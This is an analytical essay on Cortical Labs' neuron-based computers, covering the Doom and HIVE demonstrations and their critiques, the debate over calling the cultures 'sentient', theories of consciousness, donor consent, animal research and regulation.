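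Advocates usually point to the efficiency of the human brain. Feng Guo, a bioengineer at Indiana University Bloomington, told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times the brain's 20 watts for similar computing power. But a CL1 uses about as much power as a whole brain and supports only 200,000 neurons, or one for every 430,000 in the brain. Most of that power presumably goes to the pumps, heater and electronics, which might support many more cells in a future machine. For now, the brain's efficiency does not show that neurons in a computer can match it.

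### Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video in which 200,000 neurons on a CL1 played *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had built the system at a hackathon the company organised with Stanford University. The character wandered through corridors, fired its weapon and died often. Alon Loeffler, a scientist at the company, said it played "a lot like a beginner".

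Conventional software did far more here than in the grid study. A reinforcement-learning program on a separate computer received the game's images and distances to walls, and a trained encoder chose which electrodes to pulse, how fast and how strongly. The CL1 delivered the pulses and sent back spike counts, which a trained decoder turned into moves. The program couldn't calculate how changing the pulses would alter the firing, so it tried different pulses and made those that led to higher rewards more likely. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a comment in Cole's code that "the CL1 device performs NO computation".

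One objection is that the software learned the game and the cells only passed on its signals. Cole replies in *doom-neuron*, his notes on the code, that there was "zero learning" when he replaced the real spikes with random ones or with none. But his decoder received only spikes and added them up with no constant term, so without spikes its output would be the same whatever was on the screen. The test therefore shows that information about the game passed through the cells. An encoder could still do all the learning by finding out which pulses make which cells fire, even if the cells never changed.

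Cole's better evidence is that rewards kept improving after he froze the encoder. He gives no figures and doesn't say whether he also froze the decoder. Scientific American reported, also without figures, that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm alone.

Some of the criticism has gone too far. Buntz quoted Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", which means it starts to play the game by itself. In his notes, Cole was describing an optional, more complex decoder, not the simple one used in the video. He suspected that the simulator's random spikes might have caused this behavior.

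Buntz later ran the code 601 times without living neurons (*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, 2026). In the 451 runs on a data-centre chip, the player passed a modest reward threshold in 27% of episodes with the simulated signal intact, 7% with random noise and 8% with silence. It never killed an enemy. Buntz took the gap as evidence that the decoder can't do everything alone, but accepted that it doesn't show whether cells learn. Because a large gap between intact and scrambled signals appeared with no cells present, the same gap in Cole's test of the live system can't show that the cells were learning.

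### Fifteen machines and a robot dog

On 26 and 27 October 2026, the company presented HIVE, a system that links 15 CL1s, at a conference in Washington. Edwards (2026) reports preliminary results in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*. In a grid task, a DQN reached about 32% of the maximum score and the best single CL1 reached 40%. Several CL1s choosing moves together reached about 70%, and groups with specialised jobs reached about 80%. In a separate task, seven linked CL1s raised symbol recognition accuracy from about 80% to 99%.

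Simple voting could produce most of the result behind headlines such as Thompson's, which described a "hive mind" that outsmarts AI. Suppose seven independent classifiers each choose correctly between two symbols 80% of the time. The majority will be right 97% of the time, because four or more are rarely wrong together. With more than two symbols, the wrong votes are split, so the result is better still. Conventional software can count votes, and engineers have long combined weak programs in the same way. Edwards writes both that specialisation emerged without teaching and that the researchers divided the work between specialist groups, so it's unclear how much of the organisation came from the cells.

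A fair comparison would match the 15 cultures against 15 DQNs, or against one DQN with more training. The scores of 32% and 40% differ by a factor of 1.25, the same ratio as in the five-episode test of Zhou and colleagues, so this was probably the same small DQN after the same 150 steps. If so, the version with 200 times as much training, which scored about 75%, would beat the CL1s that chose moves together and come close to the specialist groups. HIVE's more practical benefit may be reliability, since the system can keep running when one culture performs poorly or stops responding. Fifteen CL1s together draw about 340 watts.

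The company also connected a culture to a robot dog, and the culture steered the dog to a target on a simple map. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, doesn't report a success rate, compare the culture with a program or explain which parts did what. Kagan told him that robots are already good at physical control but struggle to decide "where and when to do actions", which suggests that the culture chose the direction while ordinary controllers moved the legs. The demonstration shows that a culture's output can direct a physical machine, but without a success rate it adds little else to the grid study.

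Nield calls Kagan "co-founder and CEO". This suggests that Kagan had replaced Chong as chief executive by late October, and it is better evidence than the keyword in Thompson's story. But neither journalist reports a change, and both descriptions could come from the same press material.

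## Are the cultures sentient, and what might be owed to them?

In everyday English, a sentient being can feel things such as pain. There is no good evidence that Cortical Labs' cultures can feel anything, and most leading theories of consciousness suggest that they can't. Kagan and colleagues meant something else when they put "sentience" in the title of the Pong paper. They took their definition, "responsive to sensory impressions", from a 2020 paper by Friston and two others, who had made clear that they didn't mean subjective experience. Kagan also told reporters that the cultures show no signs of consciousness.

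### The dispute over the word

Thirty researchers, most of them neuroscientists, wrote to *Neuron*, the journal that had published the experiment, to challenge the claim that a single layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior" in a simulated game. Their letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), also described a "widespread negative reaction" among scientists and defended that reaction as legitimate.

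The team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that they had meant the word to be "deflationary and principled", and were using it as a technical term, like "surprise" and "belief" in the free energy principle. They denied overselling the work, but admitted that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics identified. They proposed that papers in the field include glossaries and that scientists agree on a standard vocabulary.

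The team's reply shows that it had a definition of sentience and that its claim was modest under that definition, but the team didn't explain why it used the word in the title. If a system is sentient whenever it adapts to what it senses, "learn and exhibit sentience" means hardly more than "learn", except to readers who take "sentience" in its usual sense. The team also wrote that comments on its 2021 preprint had led it to add a clear definition to the final version, but the preprint already had "sentience" in its title.

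The team's claim that they "took care not to oversell" is hard to reconcile with the company's publicity. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) quotes a 2021 post in which Cortical Labs described its creation as "an entirely new mode of being" and "lit with the promethean fire of the human mind". Science in Public's press release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, announced that living neurons "show more about how a brain works than AI ever will". The team also pointed to an analysis that found less than 9% of responses were negative, but the analysis measured how much people liked the news, not whether the wording was accurate.

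Other writers have mostly sided with the critics on the wording. Novella thought the title was far more misleading than the comparison with Pong. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch "strongly" advises against the 2022 usage, because in animal law and bioethics "sentient" means capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the word altogether in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), and cites Kagan's papers as examples of the looser use. The critics were right about the word, but that doesn't settle whether the cells feel anything.

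### Why learning isn't enough

Kagan called the system sentient because it takes in information, processes it and responds in real time. "We could find no better term to describe the device," he said, as quoted in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Brain Cells, Slime Mould, and Sentience Semantics*. The same description fits slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain. When researchers laid out food in the pattern of a large urban area, the mould grew a network much like the area's transport system. Few people would think that digging up slime mould wrongs it.

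People can also respond to something without consciously experiencing it. Some people with damage to the visual cortex react to objects that they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022), a commentary on the ethics of organoids, uses blindsight to distinguish sentience, in its authors' sense, from consciousness. It is a good example, and it also means that nobody can infer from the Pong result that the cultures feel anything.

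Having many neurons isn't enough for sentience either. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. It helps predict the sensory effects of a person's movements and registers errors in those predictions. Yet Birch finds no evidence that it produces conscious experience. People born without one have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally.

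The lack of evidence that the cultures feel anything is less reassuring than it would be in an animal. An injured animal may guard a wound or seek out a painkiller, but a culture can't do either. Its only behaviour is what the software produces from its spikes. A culture that could suffer would have no obvious way of showing it, which is the main reason to think about precautions before the evidence is clear.

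### Could the random pulses be unpleasant?

A more specific worry is that the random pulses DishBrain's cultures received after each miss were unpleasant to them, as a stimulus might well be to an animal that learned to avoid it.

Milford and colleagues base an argument on the team's own theory, the free energy principle, which Friston and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have extended to consciousness. In Friston and Solms's account, a rise in uncertainty feels unpleasant and a fall feels pleasant. If that is right, and a culture is complex enough to be conscious, the random pulses would make it suffer by design.

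Milford and colleagues then cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a global moratorium on research that might create artificial suffering. He holds that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself that makes an experience its own, has preferences that can be frustrated, and can't distance itself from the resulting bad state. Milford and colleagues think a future DishBrain might meet all these conditions. They doubt that the 2022 version was conscious, because it had far fewer neurons than a human brain. They still want such research "strictly curtailed", with limits on its uses, its duration, and the number and type of neurons, until there is some agreement on what consciousness is and how to measure it.

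Testing the company's scientists against their own theory is fair, but the argument has several gaps. Someone can accept the free energy principle as an account of learning without accepting Solms's account of feeling. Solms was also writing about departures from a "homeostatic settling point", a condition such as body temperature that an organism must keep steady to stay alive. Missing the ball doesn't threaten a culture's warmth or food. Milford and colleagues treat the feedback as information about the culture's internal state, but it arrives from outside through electrodes, as the ball's position does.

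Birch's survey of the science lists Solms among the theorists who locate the basis of feeling in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. A sheet of cortical cells has no midbrain, so Solms's theory that prediction errors are unpleasant gives little reason to expect any feeling in DishBrain. The cerebellum is also a counterexample to the simple version of the idea, since it registers prediction errors without any sign that they are felt.

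The random pulses were therefore probably not unpleasant. The cultures' tendency to move away from them isn't strong evidence of discomfort, because ordinary synaptic plasticity could explain it. The same is true of *Doom*, where the cells received electrical pulses and had no access to the violence on the screen. But if a later system had some capacity to feel, the signal it learns to avoid would be the obvious place to look for harm.

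### What theories of consciousness predict

In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (Montoya and Montoya, 2023), two psychologists compared DishBrain with four kinds of theory of consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including memory, attention and evaluation. DishBrain lacked most of these systems. Recurrent processing theory requires signals to loop back from higher brain areas to lower ones, and a flat culture has no such areas. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states, which is even less plausible in a dish.

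Only integrated information theory allowed that a culture might be conscious. The theory assigns each system a number, Φ (phi), for how much information its parts produce together that they wouldn't produce separately. Φ is measured as the amount of causally effective information that crosses the system's weakest link. On this theory, any system with Φ above zero is conscious to some degree.

Montoya and Montoya conclude that DishBrain could be conscious because its Φ, the measure used in integrated information theory, is above zero, and they call the value high. However, they infer this from its firing rates and its improvement at the game, neither of which measures Φ. Cells can fire rapidly without sharing any information. A Φ above zero would also prove very little, because on the full version of the theory even a kidney organoid has some form of consciousness. Birch considers that version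 too speculative to guide policy, and says its proponents haven't yet explained what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. A culture could therefore be conscious according to the theory without being able to suffer.

Doctors use a test called the perturbational complexity index to help detect consciousness in people who can't communicate. They stimulate the patient's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. Kagan and colleagues argue in the 2022 commentary that in a culture the index would show only that the cells are connected, and they note that poking an ants' nest also produces a complex response. Their objection is sound, because doctors can check the index against people's later reports of what they experienced, which a culture can't give.

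Birch asks whether a system is a *sentience candidate*, a more practical question than whether it is sentient. A system qualifies if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if the evidence is rich enough to help people identify risks and design precautions. His "brainstem rule" is that a neural organoid becomes a candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles.

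Nothing reported about the CL1 meets this rule. Its cultures contain cells like those of the cortex and hippocampus, with no brainstem, and a program that turns stimulation on and off isn't the same as a system that regulates arousal. But the rule is only one way for an organoid to qualify, so failing it doesn't prove that a culture is safe to ignore. Birch also doesn't accept small size as a reason for confidence. He counts bees as sentience candidates, and they have about a million neurons, roughly as many as DishBrain had cells. He was also troubled by a 2019 study in which organoids grew for ten months and developed electrical activity with some similarities to that of premature babies, although he stresses that the two were far from equivalent.

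### Kagan's programme

Kagan divides the ethics of the technology into three questions: where the cells come from, what people use them for, and how to treat a device that turns out to be intelligent. He has worked on them with outside philosophers, including Julian Savulescu. *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023) proposes weighing the technology's usefulness against foreseeable harm and the uncertainty of anything new.

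Kagan is more combative in the 2022 commentary, which responds to a proposal by Tsutomu Sawai and others to take precautions in case organoids are conscious. He and his co-authors reply that precaution requires at least some evidence, and that restricting organoids could prolong experiments on far more complex animals. They see no reason to give cells extra protection just for being human. They think a flat culture is best compared to a hydrozoan, a simple relative of the jellyfish, and the most complex organoids to an arthropod, the group that includes insects and crabs.

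The point about human cells is persuasive, since human origin alone doesn't make a cell capable of feeling. The comparison with arthropods is less helpful. The commentary notes that most countries give arthropods little or no protection, but the law doesn't show what arthropods feel. In the same year, the UK passed an animal welfare act that covers crabs and lobsters. The commentary also calls for better ways to find out whether organoids are conscious, and soon afterwards describes them as a research model "that does not experience suffering", which can't be certain while those better methods are still needed.

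Kagan's longer-term answer is *experimental neuroethics*, the use of experiments to look for the capacities that matter morally. He, Savulescu and two others argued in 2024 that scientists could investigate these capacities step by step using neurons connected to simulated worlds, which would replace some speculation with data. But finding the point at which a culture begins to feel may require building one that does. Milford and colleagues want agreement on limits before that happens, while Kagan worries that early limits would prevent scientists from finding that point. A programme of small steps could meet both concerns if outside reviewers assessed each step and had the power to stop the work.

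### A test for agency

The latest part of this programme concerns agency, roughly the capacity to act for oneself. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026), the authors argue that behaviour alone can't establish agency, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems by how they process an input I(t) into a response R(t), with ε(t) standing for random error:

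- **Class I** systems only react: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The factor α may drift over time but never depends on the input. A simple thermostat is their example.
- **Class II** systems transform the input by a fixed rule T, which can include a memory of earlier inputs: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). Their example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has previously carried.
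- **Class III** systems change the rule as they go: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, followed by Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ), where G updates the rule according to the last response.

They argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III isn't enough. To show how the classes differ, they simulated a thermostat, a memristor, and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. When they plotted output against input for a repeating signal, the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop, which is a sign of memory. The adaptive one traced a loop that gradually shifted, a sign that its rule was changing. They tested no neurons, although they say there is ample evidence that biological neural systems include all three classes.

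That makes the condition easy for a culture to meet. A simulated electrical component meets it, and so would nearly any network whose connections change with use. The condition could rule out agency in a very simple machine, but it can't distinguish a culture that deserves concern from one that doesn't.

The boundaries between the classes are also less objective than the paper suggests. Its adaptive memristor follows fixed equations too if you count its changing sensitivity as part of its memory, which would put it in Class II. The paper even lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which are the same device, in Class II.

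Kagan and colleagues say that agency isn't the same as feeling, and that belonging to Class III doesn't give a system moral status. They hold that only *conscious* agency would. This may be too strict, because a creature that could feel pain but had little control over its actions would still have an interest in not being hurt. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, to which Savulescu belongs, published a piece on slime mould with a different view, that the ability to feel is plausibly enough by itself for some moral status.

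Chong's name doesn't appear on the Pong paper, the 2022 commentary, the reply to Balci or the agency paper. He argues for the technology by pointing to how intelligent and energy-efficient it could become. That argument is in tension with Kagan's reassurances, which depend on the cultures being very simple. If the company came close to the general intelligence its founders set out to build, comparisons with hydrozoans would no longer apply.

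### Donors and animals

People can have a stake in these cultures even if the cultures feel nothing. The human cells in the DishBrain experiment came from lines that began with foreskin tissue from newborns. Newborns can't consent, so the decision would have fallen to their parents. The company now says it uses blood from adult donors, whom it can ask for consent directly.

An adult's signature solves the problem only if the donor knows what the cells are for. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* discusses stem cell lines whose donors never heard that their cells might be used in this kind of research. Stem cells can keep multiplying long after the donation. If a person agreed to medical research, it isn't clear that they also agreed to let strangers rent neurons grown from their cells for uses such as playing *Doom*. A good consent form would explicitly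 mention commercial computing and explain whether a donor can withdraw later.

The strongest argument for the technology is that it could spare animals. Human neurons might show how a drug affects human cells better than a mouse can, but Kagan and colleagues say in their reply to Balci that cultures can't replace animal research completely. DishBrain used neurons from mouse embryos, which the CL1 experiments avoid by using human stem cells.

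However, a good alternative doesn't guarantee that fewer animals die, because laboratories might use cultures in addition to mice. Scientists adopted the maxim "replace, reduce and refine" more than fifty years ago, and Birch notes that the number of animals in research has risen drastically since then. The argument also applies to only some of what Cortical Labs sells. It supports drug testing and the study of disease, but a culture that steers a robot dog isn't replacing a laboratory animal. Chinaia and Lavazza (2022) made a similar distinction in a commentary printed next to Kagan's. They saw the case for implanting human organoids in animals for medical research, but found connecting organoids to machines much harder to justify.

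### Who makes the rules?

The DishBrain team worked under Australia's national statement on research with humans and its code for the use of animals, and obtained institutional approval. Milford and colleagues complain that the paper's ethics statement is "surprisingly short" and says little about the issues the experiment raised. The national rules mainly protect cell donors and the animals scientists use, and weren't designed to protect a culture. A news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says that human neural organoids fall outside existing regulations for both human and animal research.

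Cloud customers may face even less scrutiny. The company reportedly wants buyers of a CL1 to obtain ethical approval, but someone who rents one from abroad handles no tissue, and a university ethics committee may never learn of their work. In practice, the company would then decide what a customer may do to the cells.

This matters little while the cultures are so simple. If one became a sentience candidate, Birch would consider a ban or moratorium on that type, or else an ethical review that weighs the harm of each experiment against its benefits, as in animal research. *Organoid Ethical Typology* similarly argues that potentially sentient organoids should receive the same treatment as other sentient research subjects. Under such a review, testing a drug on a culture would be much easier to justify than training it to play a video game.

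Cortical Labs has an obvious interest in where that threshold lies, and its chief scientific officer is helping to define the terms. The 2022 commentary openly declares that Kagan and Daniela Duc worked for the company. But when the team assured Balci and the other critics that it had "engaged with independent ethicists", the paper it cited was this same commentary, and half of its four authors were company employees. Working with ethicists as co-authors is useful, but it isn't independent review. (The critics' own declaration was incomplete too. Balci and colleagues reported no competing interests for the two main writers and didn't ask the other 28.)

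None of this makes Kagan's arguments wrong, and several of them are good. He and his staff know the cultures better than anyone else, so they should supply much of the evidence, but people who don't profit from selling the cultures should decide when one needs protection.
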